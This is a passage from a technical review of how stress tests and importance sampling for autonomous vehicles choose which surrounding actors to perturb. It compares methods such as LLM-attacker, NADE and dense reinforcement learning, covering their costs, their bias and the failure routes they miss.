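At least one of these methods did more damage than every alternative in 17 of 18 tasks, which covered simulated battles, taxi services and flocking with 50 to 400 members. In one taxi task, disturbing 36 of 50 members left the team with a reward of 366 when the planned method chose them and 617 when they were chosen at random. Other wins may be due to chance. In the smallest battle task, for example, the corresponding rewards were 282 and 298, with reported spreads of 17 and 77.

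The planned method beat the greedy one in 10 of the 18 tasks. Li and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the planned method works better when more members can be disturbed. It won four of the six comparisons with the largest sets and four of the six with the smallest, though some of its widest margins came with large sets.

Choosing the members with the most connections worked only slightly better than choosing at random. In the battle task, members in the middle of the crowd had many neighbours, but those at the front did most of the fighting. Closeness on the road has a similar weakness, since an actor can be near many others without affecting the outcome.

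These results concern the worst that a set of members could do, however unlikely that behaviour is. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure, so it would need to weigh a member's influence against the probability of the disturbance. A loss of reward also may not amount to a failure, so the tester must decide how large a loss counts as one.

In a team, much of a member's influence may pass through others. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) divides an action's effect into the part due to other members' responses and the part due to changes in the environment. In one experiment, a member that only gives instructions told another to pick up a different object. The whole effect came from the other members' responses, because the instructor could not move anything itself. The instructor would have seemed irrelevant under a score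 based on physical contact.

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, found the same pattern in simulated drone swarms, where disturbing one drone's position readings could make a different drone crash. The tester therefore had to choose a pair made up of the drone to disturb and the drone that might fail. One of their methods represents the influence between drones as a graph and ranks pairs by how central they are in it. For one swarm-control algorithm, this ranking raised the success rate more than tenfold and the complete method found failures in 48.8% of cases on average, but the method found no failures for another algorithm.

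Yao and colleagues give two reasons for this. The graph's estimates of influence were wrong when the swarm was connected differently, and the search that followed needed careful tuning. Their method observes how one drone responds to different disturbances of another and uses those responses to choose the pair. It succeeded in 60.2% and 86.5% of cases on the two algorithms. The new method also changed the search, so better selection doesn't explain all of the improvement, but the selection step alone raised its success rate more than fivefold. Measuring responses took longer than ranking pairs from a graph.

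## How much search selection saves

Every relevance score takes time to compute, and some take hours to develop. Selection is worthwhile only if it saves more time than it takes, by shrinking the space of disturbances, producing more failures per attempt, or making each attempt faster.

*KG-ASG* searches a smaller space. It considers 32 possible trajectories per vehicle and disturbs at most three vehicles. Three vehicles have 32³ = 32,768 combinations of trajectories, while ten would have about 10¹⁵. The size of the space is again a poor guide to running time, because *KG-ASG* doesn't search every combination. It picks the main adversary's trajectory first and then fits the supporting vehicles' trajectories to it, so it compares only about 96 trajectories.

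The other two savings are easier to measure. If an attempt takes c seconds and has probability p of producing a failure, then finding F failures takes about

S + F × c/p

seconds, where S is the time spent developing the score. Good selection raises p and may lower c, but it often raises S.

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* reports both c and p. Its method, ScenGE, used 0.024 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) per scenario and caused a collision in 82.0% of them. AdvSim, an earlier method, used 0.06 GPU-hours per scenario and caused a collision in 41.7%. That is 0.029 GPU-hours per collision for ScenGE and 0.144 for AdvSim, about five times as much, because AdvSim used 2.5 times as much computing time per scenario and caused collisions about half as often. We can't attribute either difference to the choice of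 vehicles, because ScenGE also creates its adversary differently and generates 20 variations from each script, which spreads the language model's computing time over more scenarios.

Corso and colleagues split a scene into pairs of vehicles and found 10 to 100 times as many failures as importance sampling did. The gains were this large in both a two-vehicle and a five-vehicle scene. Choosing which vehicle to disturb can't explain the gain in the two-vehicle scene, because only one vehicle there could be disturbed.

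### LLM-attacker's comparison of selection rules

*LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) varies only the rule for choosing vehicles. One of the rules is a scoring function that the language model Llama 3.1 8B writes as code.

The system first prompts the model to choose the factors that matter, consider how they change over time, and weight them. It runs the resulting code on recorded traffic, disturbs the vehicles the code selects, and measures how often the ego vehicle crashes. It then uses a second prompt to give the model the code and its success rate and request improvements, and a third to request a new version. In later rounds, the model also receives the previous version and its results.

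Because a language model's output varies, each round produces up to 11 candidate functions. The system tests them one at a time on a small scale and keeps the first that beats the current function, or the best of the 11 if none does. Once the success rate is high, the model may at first change only the weights, since a larger rewrite could undo earlier progress. The researchers ran the process three times and used the best function in their experiments.

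The researchers took 485 complex scenes from Waymo's public motion dataset and rebuilt them in MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator. A forecasting network proposed likely trajectories for each selected vehicle, or *attacker*, and the system chose the trajectories with the highest estimated likelihood of collision. The researchers tested a replayed ego, which follows its recorded path whatever happens around it, and a trained ego, which learned to drive by reinforcement learning and can brake or steer away.

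The other three rules choose vehicles at random, by shortest time-to-collision, or by *kinetic field*, which represents the danger from moving vehicles as a field. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the ego crashed, first for the replayed ego and then for the trained one.

| Attackers | Random | Time-to-collision | Kinetic field | Learned function | Time per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
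| 1 | 18.13% / 22.08% | 54.17% / 37.92% | 57.71% / 37.50% | 63.54% / 45.00% | 0.197 s |
| 2 | 38.96% / 26.88% | 76.25% / 45.42% | 83.13% / 44.58% | 90.42% / 50.83% | 0.263 s |
| 3 | 51.67% / 33.3% | 82.29% / 50.21% | 88.13% / 47.08% | 91.88% / 54.79% | 0.377 s |
| 4 | 59.17% / 36.88% | 85.42% / 53.96% | 89.79% / 50.83% | 92.92% / 54.79% | 0.450 s |
| 5 | 63.75% / 36.88% | 87.50% / 53.96% | 91.88% / 54.79% | 93.54% / 54.79% | 0.535 s |

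These percentages correspond to whole numbers of scenarios out of 480, not 485, so the results probably leave out five scenarios. Choosing a single attacker with the learned function made the replayed ego crash in 305 scenarios, compared with 260 for time-to-collision and 87 for random choice.

Any sensible selection rule gives most of the gain over random choice. With the replayed ego, time-to-collision beats random choice by 36 points, and the learned function beats it by 45. With the trained ego, the leads are 16 and 23 points.

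With one attacker, the learned function beat time-to-collision by 9.4 points on the replayed ego and 7.1 on the trained one. With independent samples of this size, chance could produce a gap of about 6 points, so both leads are probably real. But the system had revised the learned function repeatedly to raise its success rate, and nobody had tuned the other rules. The paper doesn't mention keeping separate scenes for the final comparison, so part of each lead may come from fitting the function to the test scenes.

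Time-to-collision can select the wrong car, as in one example where the ego turns left at a junction across oncoming traffic. Time-to-collision selects a car entering from the right, and the kinetic field selects a car in the lane to the ego's right, but neither car hits the ego. The learned function selects the oncoming car, which collides with the ego when the ego fails to react in time. This fits with Westhofen and colleagues rejecting time-to-collision for left turns, although Mei and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their method and don't report how often such cases occur.

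### Crashes that need no attacker

Random attackers made the trained ego crash in 22.08% of scenarios and the replayed ego in 18.13%, even though the trained ego can avoid attackers. This is probably because the trained ego often crashes without being attacked. In another experiment in the same paper, egos trained on ordinary recorded traffic crashed in 22.61% of 100 undisturbed test scenes.

That experiment used separate training runs and may have used different scenes, so its figure is only a rough baseline. It suggests that disturbing one random vehicle caused almost no additional crashes, and that up to half of the crashes attributed to the learned function would have happened anyway. Subtracting the baseline leaves about 22 percentage points for the learned function and 15 for time-to-collision, which makes the learned function's relative advantage larger than the raw percentages suggest.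 Testers could measure the baseline directly by also running every scene undisturbed.

A replayed ego can't react, so success rates against it mainly measure whether a vehicle can reach its recorded path in time. *KG-ASG* succeeded in 92.60% of scenarios with a replayed ego but only 39.00% with a trained one. The ranking of methods can also change. In the same comparison, the method SAGE beat *SEAL* on the replayed ego, 76.15% to 63.93%, but lost on the trained one, 28.42% to 31.40%. A selection rule that saves many attempts on a replayed ego may therefore save far fewer on a system that can react.

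### Choosing better or disturbing more

A tester with a poor selection rule can compensate by disturbing more vehicles. On the replayed ego, three random attackers (51.67%) did nearly as well as one chosen by time-to-collision (54.17%), and five random attackers (63.75%) matched one chosen by the learned function (63.54%). But the time per scenario rose from 0.197 s with one attacker to 0.377 s with three and 0.535 s with five. On the trained ego, even five random attackers did slightly worse than one chosen by time-to-collision.

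For the better rules, most of the gain on the replayed ego comes from the second attacker. It raises the learned function's success rate by 27 points, while the third adds only 1.5, partly because a rate above 90% leaves little room for improvement. On the trained ego, the gains shrink more gradually. The second attacker adds 5.8 points for the learned function, the third adds 4.0, and further attackers add nothing. The kinetic field still gains 4.0 points from its fifth attacker.

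Mei and colleagues conclude that two attackers give the best balance between success and computing time. Dividing the success rate by the time per scenario supports this only for the replayed ego. There, the learned function produces 3.2 crashes per second of computing with one attacker, 3.4 with two and 2.4 with three. On the trained ego it produces 2.3, 1.9 and 1.5, so one attacker is most efficient if the tester has plenty of scenes. A tester with few scenes may still prefer two or three attackers, because they cause crashes in more of them.

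Careful selection also matters less as the number of attackers grows, because a rule that picks five vehicles can rank the important one fifth and still include it. On the trained ego, the learned function's lead over time-to-collision shrinks from 7.1 points with one attacker to 0.8 with four or five.

Extra vehicles may have got in each other's way in ScenGE, but none of the success rates Mei and colleagues report in *LLM-attacker* falls as attackers are added. ScenGE's background vehicles support a separate adversary, while each attacker in *LLM-attacker* tries to hit the ego vehicle.

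The success rate also doesn't account for how probable the disturbances were, and a crash that needs unusual driving from three vehicles will usually be less likely than one that needs it from only one. Good selection may also reduce how unusual the driving has to be. Mei and colleagues found that the rate of abnormal *jerk*, or sudden changes in acceleration, was 3.2% for random attackers, 2.0% for those chosen by time-to-collision and 1.8% for those chosen by the learned function. A badly placed vehicle probably has to drive more abruptly to reach the ego.

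### What a score costs to develop

Developing the learned function took an average of 4.42 hours per run, 2.10 for the language model's reasoning and 2.32 for simulation. The researchers ran the process three times and kept the best result, so obtaining the function they used took about 13 hours in total.

Attacking 480 scenes with one attacker takes only about 95 s at the reported speed. Even a single development run therefore took about 170 times as long as the test it was meant to improve. The formula above gives the number of crashes at which development pays for itself:

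F = S / (c/p₁ − c/p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the old rule and the new one. On the trained ego, time-to-collision needs 0.197/0.3792 = 0.520 s per crash and the learned function needs 0.197/0.45 = 0.438 s. Saving 0.082 s per crash repays 4.42 hours after about 195,000 crashes. Compared with random choice, the learned function pays for itself after about 35,000. Time-to-collision captures much of the benefit with almost no development.

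The function would make up for its development time after fewer crashes in a slow simulator. If each attempt took a minute, the same function would break even against time-to-collision after about 640 crashes on the trained ego. This assumes that the tester can develop the function in a fast simulator and use it in a slow one without losing accuracy. Developing it in the slow simulator would make the 2.32 hours of simulation much longer. The paper doesn't specify whether its 0.197 s includes simulating the drive. If it doesn't, the break-even point comes sooner than 195,000 crashes.

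Reusing a score on several systems or road types can save training time but make the crashes less informative. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* reports results for CARS on Chinese highways and German roundabouts without retraining the model that controls its adversary. The share of crashes that a careful driver would have avoided fell from 88.7% in city traffic to 76.4% on the highways and 57.5% at the roundabouts.

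Producing training labels can take more effort than the attempts they save. The percentages in *SafeMVDrive* fit the following counts for its 250 test scenes. The closest-vehicle rule picked 246 vehicles, of which 130 could hit the ego. The trained image model may answer that no vehicle in a scene is suitable, so it picked only 136, of which 102 could hit the ego. The model avoided 110 attempts but found 28 fewer possible collisions.

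To train the model, the researchers labelled 1,500 other scenes by simulating an attack by each candidate vehicle. If each scene had one candidate on average, that took 1,500 simulated attacks. The model saves 0.44 attempts per scene, so it would take about 3,400 scenes to save that many. This estimate excludes the model's 2,600 training steps on four graphics processors. Over those 3,400 scenes, the model would find about 380 fewer possible collisions than the closest-vehicle rule.

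Finding the best possible selection can be even harder. Li and colleagues classify choosing the most vulnerable members of a large team as NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. A practical score has to approximate the answer, because computing it exactly could take longer than the search it is meant to shorten.

A tester could instead spend the time on more attempts with the same actors. When a reactive ego escapes, *KG-ASG* adjusts the attack based on how it escaped, for instance by delaying the danger if the ego braked early. Up to five retries raised the success rate by 8.0, 7.2 and 14.0 percentage points against three reactive controllers, but roughly doubled the average time per scene, from 5.53 s to 10.91 s. These gains are at least as large as the learned function's 7.1-point lead over time-to-collision, though the experiments are too different for a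 direct comparison.

### Success per scenario and simulations to a first failure

*LLM-attacker* measures success rates by attacking each of many scenes once. A failure search usually makes many attempts in the same scene, so the tester needs to know how many simulations it takes to find the first failure. Suppose two rules each cause a crash on the first attempt in five scenes out of ten. In the other five, the first rule succeeds on its second attempt, while the second rule never succeeds because it doesn't perturb the actor needed to cause a crash. Both rules have a first-attempt success rate of 50%, but the first finds a failure in every scene, in 1.5 attempts on average, while the second never finds the failures in half of the scenes.

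The success rates also reflect a narrow kind of attack. Mei and colleagues assume that the vehicles' future movements are independent of one another. They estimate the chance of a successful attack by multiplying one term per attacker, and each term combines how likely the attacker's trajectory is with how likely that trajectory is to hit the ego. For a given ego path, each term depends on only one attacker, so the system can choose each trajectory separately. In the six-actor scene, it would tend to send B into the ego. Nothing in the estimate favors keeping B alongside as a barrier while A brakes, so the failure that needs both actors could occur only by accident. The development process also rewarded the learned function for success at this kind of attack, so it may be no better than the other rules at finding vehicles that cause a failure together.

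Two rules with the same success rate can find different failures. On the trained ego, the learned function reached a 54.79% success rate with three, four and five attackers, and the kinetic field reached the same rate with five. Mei and colleagues report that methods with this rate caused collisions in different scenarios. Using two such rules together would therefore cause crashes in more than 54.79% of scenarios, but the paper doesn't give the overlap, so we can't tell how many more.

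No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how many simulations a search needs to find its first failure with and without actor selection, at an equal budget. Such a study would run the same search on the same scenes twice, once allowing it to perturb every actor and once only the selected ones. It would have to count the simulations used to compute the selection score and include the searches that ran out of budget without finding a failure. Leaving those searches out would favour a selection rule that finds easy failures quickly but makes difficult ones impossible to find.

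*From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much search selection saves, because it counts search steps to the first collision. Its method searches for dangerous conflicts and, after every five rounds, spends five more trying to turn the most critical one into a collision. However, the three methods it compares differ in how they search, not in which actors they select, and its random scenes place only three other vehicles around the ego vehicle.

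Koren and colleagues' older comparison of searches with one and two pedestrians is only weak evidence of how much selection saves. The difference depended heavily on the search method. The one-pedestrian scene also left out the second pedestrian, whereas a selection rule would keep that pedestrian in the scene without perturbing them.

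## Letting the unselected actors behave normally: selection when estimating failure rates

Engineers need examples of a car's failures to repair it, but a regulator deciding whether to allow it on public roads needs to know how often it fails. Counting the crashes in a search doesn't measure this, because the search provoked them. A car that crashes in half of the search's runs may crash only once in a million runs of ordinary traffic.

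The direct way to measure a failure rate is to simulate ordinary traffic and count the failures. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of runs needed as (1 − μ)/(μr²), where μ is the probability of failure in one run and r is the relative error the tester will accept. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes about 10⁸ runs, and a rate of one in a billion takes about 10¹¹.

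### Importance sampling with only some actors tilted

Importance sampling can reduce this number greatly. Let x stand for everything the actors do in a run, p(x) for its probability in ordinary traffic, and F(x) for the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester draws runs from a *tilted* distribution q, in which dangerous behaviour is more likely, and calculates

estimate = (1/n) × Σᵢ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

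The weight w is called the *likelihood ratio*. A failure that q makes a thousand times more common counts for a thousandth. The expected value of the estimate is

Σₓ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x) = Σₓ p(x) F(x) = μ.

Because q cancels, the estimate is correct on average, or *unbiased*, as long as q(x) is above zero for every failure that could happen in ordinary traffic.

Now suppose the tester tilts only the selected actors, a set K, and lets the others behave as they ordinarily would. If all actors choose their movements independently given the current state s, the probability of a run is a product with one factor per actor per step. The factors of the unselected actors are the same in p and q, so they cancel:

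w(x) = ∏ₖ ∏ᵢ p(uᵢₖ | sₖ)/q(uᵢₖ | sₖ), with i running over K only,

where uᵢₖ is what actor i does at step k. The simulator's own response cancels in the same way. The unselected actors can still do anything they do in ordinary traffic, so the estimate stays unbiased if q leaves some probability for every movement of a selected actor that could be part of a failure.

In the six-actor scene, suppose A brakes hard with probability 0.001 per step and the tester raises this to 0.1. Each step in which A brakes hard multiplies the run's weight by 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and any other step multiplies it by 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. A ten-step run in which A brakes hard once has a weight of about 0.026. If C also brakes hard in that run, the weight doesn't change.

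Tilting every actor would make the weights very uneven. A common way to measure this is to divide the number of runs by the average squared weight, which gives the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. With only A tilted as above, 100,000 runs are as informative as about 36,000 equally weighted ones. With all six actors tilted in the same way, that number falls to about 200, and with thirty actors it is less than one. The average squared weight grows exponentially with the number of tilted actors, and *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives this growth as the reason why most importance-sampling tests cover only short scenes with few road users. Selecting actors saves search time, and in a crowd importance sampling may not work without it.

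### What hard pruning estimates

Hard pruning violates the condition for an unbiased estimate. If the tester fixes C to its recorded path, q gives zero probability to everything else C might do, and no weight can correct for runs that never happen. More runs only bring the estimate closer to the failure rate when C always drives as recorded, instead of the failure rate when C behaves normally.

That rate is too low if C's braking causes failures, but hard pruning can also make the estimate too high. Suppose the tester makes F replay a recording in which it follows the ego at a steady 15 m/s. When the ego brakes for A, F hits it, although a real driver would usually have braked too.

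The true failure rate is the average of these fixed-behaviour rates over everything the unselected actors might do, weighted by how likely each behaviour is. Soft pruning estimates this average by drawing fresh ordinary behaviour for those actors in every run.

### Unbiased estimates that are usually too low

Soft pruning can still give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose the true failure rate is 10⁻⁶ per run, with 10⁻⁷ from failures through the selected actors and 9 × 10⁻⁷ from failures through the unselected ones. The tester tilts the selected actors so that they cause a failure in 1% of runs, and each of these failures has a weight of 10⁻⁵. In 100,000 runs, about 1,000 such failures give an estimate of 10⁻⁷, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.94 to 1.06 × 10⁻⁷.

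Failures caused by the unselected actors still happen at their ordinary rate, so the tester should expect 0.09 of them in the whole campaign. Because the selected actors did nothing unusual, each such failure has a weight near 1 and adds about 1/100,000 = 10⁻⁵ to the estimate.

| Failures through unselected actors | Share of campaigns | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | About 10⁻⁷ |
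| One | 8% | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Two or more | 0.4% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ or higher |

The average estimate over all campaigns equals the true rate of 10⁻⁶, as the theory predicts, but no single campaign produces an estimate close to it. Most campaigns give a tenth of the true rate, with a narrow interval. The rest give at least ten times the true rate, and a tester who gets that result may be tempted to dismiss the one heavily weighted crash behind it as an outlier.

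The interval is narrow because it reflects only the variation among the failures that occurred. A more cautious tester would treat the unselected actors separately. If they cause no failures in n ordinary runs, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that their failure rate is below about 3/n. Here that bound is 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 300 times the estimate.

The same reasoning limits how much computing the method can save. If a share f of the failure rate comes through unselected actors, importance sampling can reduce the number of runs by a factor of at most 1/f. With f = 0.9, that is a factor of about 1.1.

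### The naturalistic and adversarial driving environment

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, built a highway simulation that tilts at most one vehicle at a time. They took ordinary behaviour from recordings of drivers in Michigan. Each second, every vehicle chooses among 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to either side or one of 31 levels of acceleration. For each vehicle i and manoeuvre u, the method calculates

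Vᵢ(u | s) = p(uᵢ = u | s) × P(crash between i and the ego | s, uᵢ = u).

The sum of Vᵢ over all manoeuvres is the vehicle's *criticality*, Cᵢ(s). It estimates how likely the vehicle is to crash with the ego from the current state if it behaves ordinarily. The vehicle with the highest criticality becomes the *principal other vehicle* if its criticality is above a threshold, such as zero. A moment with a principal other vehicle is a *critical moment*. The method perturbs only the principal other vehicle, and only at critical moments.

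The principal vehicle then draws its manoeuvre from a mixture:

q(u | s) = ε × p(u | s) + (1 − ε) × V(u | s)/C(s).

The part weighted by ε keeps every ordinary manoeuvre possible, which makes the estimate unbiased. It also limits the weight's growth at any critical moment to a factor of 1/ε.

Suppose in the six-actor scene B cuts in during the next second with probability 0.002, and a cut-in leads to a crash with probability 0.05. A brakes hard with probability 0.001, which leads to a crash with probability 0.01. B's criticality is 10⁻⁴ and A's is 10⁻⁵, so B becomes the principal vehicle even though its time-to-collision is infinite. With ε = 0.5, B now cuts in with probability 0.501. The run's weight is multiplied by about 0.004 if B cuts in and by 2 if it doesn't.

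Criticality suits a failure search better than the simpler scores because it combines how dangerous a manoeuvre is with how probable it is. But it counts only crashes between the ego and the vehicle being scored, so C scores zero while A is between C and the ego.

The method chooses a vehicle again every second, so it can disturb several in turn. In one of the crashes it found, the ego changed lanes to avoid a vehicle cutting in and hit another that was also cutting in. Feng and colleagues justify the limit of one vehicle at a time by noting that 91.5% of fatal injuries on US roads in 2018 came from crashes involving one or two vehicles. The count of vehicles involved probably leaves out those that contribute to a crash without being hit.

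The experiments tested two simulated egos, one following standard driving formulas and one trained by reinforcement learning. Each run covered 400 m, and the experiments measured how many runs were needed for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%.

| Ego | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs with tilting | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formulas | 4.39 × 10⁷ | 8.74 × 10⁴ | About 500 |
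| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 × 10⁸ | 2.32 × 10⁴ | About 6,000 |

The method changed only 1.7% and 1.5% of the manoeuvres made by nearby vehicles. But the speed-ups are uncertain. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times for each of three values of ε, the average number of runs for the second ego was between 2,270 and 9,400, well below the figure in the table. A rule that stops the test once the interval looks narrow also has the problem described in the previous example, because the interval looks narrowest when the rare, heavily weighted failures haven't occurred.

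The second ego crashed in 4.6% of the tilted runs. That is about 285,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic, where its estimated rate is one accident per 1.54 million miles, but the number of runs needed fell by a factor of only 6,000. The crashes had very unequal weights, so many of them added little to the estimate. How often a method provokes crashes is therefore a poor guide to how well it measures their rate.

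The estimates agreed with those from ordinary traffic, which is good evidence that the method wasn't missing most of the failures in this simulation. But with intervals of plus or minus 30%, it could have missed a fifth of them without anyone noticing. The check was feasible only because the simulation was simple, and even then the ordinary runs for the second ego took about 65 hours on 500 processor cores.

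The speed-ups combine the effects of choosing which vehicle to tilt, when to tilt it, and towards which manoeuvre. Feng and colleagues varied ε but did not compare the principal vehicle with a random one or the closest one, so we don't know how much of the gain came from choosing the right vehicle. No later study in this line of work appears to have isolated this effect.

### Dense reinforcement learning

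In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide what the background vehicles do. Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and contains no information about how to cause a crash. Their method deletes the non-critical moments from each training run and joins the critical ones together, so the network learns only from moments that could affect the outcome.

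Liu and Feng explain why this helps. Suppose a share ρ of the data contains all the useful information and the rest is noise that averages to zero. If the size of the learning signal is independent of which data are useful, training only on the useful share reduces the signal's variance by a factor of at least 1/ρ. For ρ = 10⁻⁶, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

The reported speed-up over testing in ordinary traffic was 10³ to 10⁵ times. The researchers also drove a real automated vehicle on highway and city test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated traffic. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), Shuo Feng expects the approach to work for medical robots and aircraft too. These results come from road driving. For a ship or a surgical robot, a tester would first need good data on how the surroundings ordinarily behave.

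### When the surrogate model is wrong

Criticality depends on the probability that the ego will crash, which the tester doesn't know, so Feng and colleagues calculated that probability for a *surrogate model*, a simple stand-in for the ego. If the surrogate avoids a crash that the real ego would have, the method gives the other vehicle a criticality of zero and doesn't perturb it.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed that this can happen in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They simulated an ego overtaking two other vehicles and chose a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the ego. Although the method was unbiased in theory, its estimated crash rate did not reach the true rate, which they knew from runs in ordinary traffic.

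Averaging the crash probabilities of three surrogates (normal, aggressive and cautious) fixed the problem for all three egos that Yang and colleagues tested, because a vehicle now got a positive criticality if any of the surrogates could crash with it. The method needed 27 to 36 times fewer runs than ordinary traffic. They then adjusted the mix of surrogates to match each ego's test results, which raised the speed-up to between 43 and 46 times. Their proof that this adjustment works assumes that the surrogates together identify every critical state of the real ego. Choosing varied surrogates makes this more likely, but a tester can't easily confirm it for a black-box system.

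*Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) and its longer successor, *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022), keep the same division between tilted and ordinary variables but change the analysis of the results by using *control variates*. These are quantities with a known average that rise and fall with the estimate, so subtracting them removes some of its random variation. They are *sparse* because they use only the critical variables.

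A theorem in the 2021 paper shows why this can't correct a bad choice of actors. It divides the variance of the estimate into two parts:

variance = μ² × (mismatch between q and the best possible tilt of the selected actors) + D.

D is large when the selected actors' behaviour does not determine whether a failure occurs. In the earlier example, D is about 9 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a million times the mismatch. A better tilt or control variates based on the selected actors' behaviour can reduce the mismatch but not D.

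### The method in 2025 and 2026

The selection rule has hardly changed since 2021. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes a safety test for third parties that still tilts only the vehicle with the highest criticality. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, keep this rule and use a model of human driving as the surrogate. (Their printed formula for the tilt omits the ordinary-behaviour part that their text describes. Without that part, the estimate could be biased.)

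Simulated drivers who never make mistakes hardly ever crash, so Liu and colleagues give each vehicle in the ordinary traffic a small probability of overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. They then adjust the probabilities of different errors, changing each probability by at most a factor of two per round, until the mix of simulated crash types matches real statistics.

This matters for soft pruning because the unselected actors can cause only the failures the traffic model allows. "Unbiased" means the estimate is correct on average for the simulated traffic, not for real roads. If the model's drivers never brake without a reason, C never will either, however many runs the tester makes. Matching the overall mix of crash types gives some protection, but a model could match it and still misrepresent how cars farther from the crash behave.

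### Missed routes to failure

Statisticians have studied this kind of underestimation in other rare-event problems, such as overloaded queues and financial losses. They describe the set of failures by its *dominating points*, each of which is the most likely failure in its region and so represents a separate way to fail. In the six-actor scene, one dominating point might be A braking hard while B blocks the left lane, and another might be E stepping into the road. Importance sampling is efficient if q is a mixture that includes a tilt towards every dominating point.

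Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that the estimate can be too low if the mixture misses a route to failure. Suppose X is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a failure occurs if X is at least γ or at most −kγ. The tester knows only about the upper route and draws X from a normal distribution centred on γ. The estimate is unbiased, but with any realistic number of runs it settles near the probability of the upper route alone. The error calculated from the sample stays small, so the usual checks don't detect the problem.

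Setting γ = 5.2 and k = 0.92 gives the upper route a probability of 10⁻⁷ and the lower one about 9 × 10⁻⁷, as in the earlier example. The chance of drawing a failure on the lower route then falls to about 10⁻²³ per run, because the tester has tilted the only variable away from this more likely route. Leaving an actor unselected is safer than tilting it in the wrong direction, because an unselected actor keeps its ordinary failure rate.

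If the tester knows of several routes to failure, *multiple importance sampling* can cover them. Suppose half of the runs tilt A and B, and the other half make E's failures 10,000 times more common. To weight each run, the tester divides p by the average of the two tilted distributions, whichever one produced the run. A failure caused by E then has a weight of about 1/5,000 instead of 1, even if it happened by chance in a run that tilted A and B. With 100,000 runs, each such failure adds about 2 × 10⁻⁹ to the estimate instead of 10⁻⁵.

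Corso and colleagues recommend this approach in their 2022 paper and also describe a version that includes ordinary traffic in the mixture. If ordinary traffic is one of M equally weighted distributions, no importance weight can exceed M, but an unknown route to failure is no easier to find. In their test on an inverted pendulum, adaptive stress testing again concentrated on one kind of failure, so a tester who designs the tilt from its results may miss some routes from the start.

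### Certificates against underestimation

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. They first collect runs with any search method and train a neural network to separate failures from safe runs. They then adjust the network's threshold so that it classifies a run as safe only if the evidence guarantees it, which makes the predicted failure set at least as large as the true one. Finally, they compute the dominating points of the predicted set and use importance sampling tilted towards each of them.

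Their *relaxed efficiency certificate* limits the chance of underestimating the true rate μ by more than a chosen fraction η:

P(estimate < (1 − η)μ) ≤ δ,

with a number of runs that grows only polynomially in log(1/μ). Overestimates of any size are allowed.

The guarantee depends on an assumption called *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that if a run is a failure, any run at least as extreme in every variable is also a failure. One safe run then proves that all milder runs are safe. The assumption is plausible for A, since harder braking is more dangerous, but it is false for E's speed. At 2.5 m/s, E clears the ego's path before the ego arrives, as in the earlier calculation, but at a walking pace of 1.5 m/s, E is still in the path and the ego hits it. A tester might avoid this problem by describing E's movement with different variables, but would have to do the same for every actor.

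The certificate also covers only the variables the network receives. To include failures caused by the unselected actors, the tester would have to add those actors' behaviour to the network's input, which would make the problem as large as it was before selection.

An upper bound may also be too loose to compare two cars with similar failure rates. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) therefore drops the cautious threshold and estimates the rate directly. Its method needed 43 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling to reach a relative error of 10%, and over 600 times fewer in a test of a traffic-sign classifier. But the method assumes that the network has learned the true failure set, so a route missing from the training runs can again make the estimate too low without warning.

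## Failures that selection hides

A tester who disturbs only a few actors can defend the choice by arguing that the others would have added nothing. Lin and colleagues make a version of this argument for CCDiff. They reason that each actor responds mainly to a few nearby ones, so steering the rest would make the traffic less realistic without helping to cause a collision. For the argument to hold in general, five things must be true:

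1. Actors affect the ego directly, not through one another.
2. Each actor matters or doesn't, whatever the others do.
3. A failure is a collision.
4. The tested system ignores the actors that people consider irrelevant.
5. The actors that matter when the tester chooses are the ones that matter later.

Each premise has exceptions, and some of them are easier to live with than others.

### Influence through another actor

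Agent C can cause a crash without coming near the ego. C brakes, agent A brakes to avoid C, and the ego hits A. A search that uses hard pruning and selects only agents A and E can't find this crash because it never perturbs C.

A defender of pruning can answer that the search doesn't need to perturb C. It can make A brake at the same moment and just as hard, and the ego will crash into A in the same way.

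Drivers nearly always brake when the car in front does, but rarely brake hard for no reason. Adaptive stress testing looks for probable failures, so when a simulated crash substitutes unprompted braking for a reaction to the car in front, the method may rank that crash too low, or discard it if the tester has set a minimum probability.

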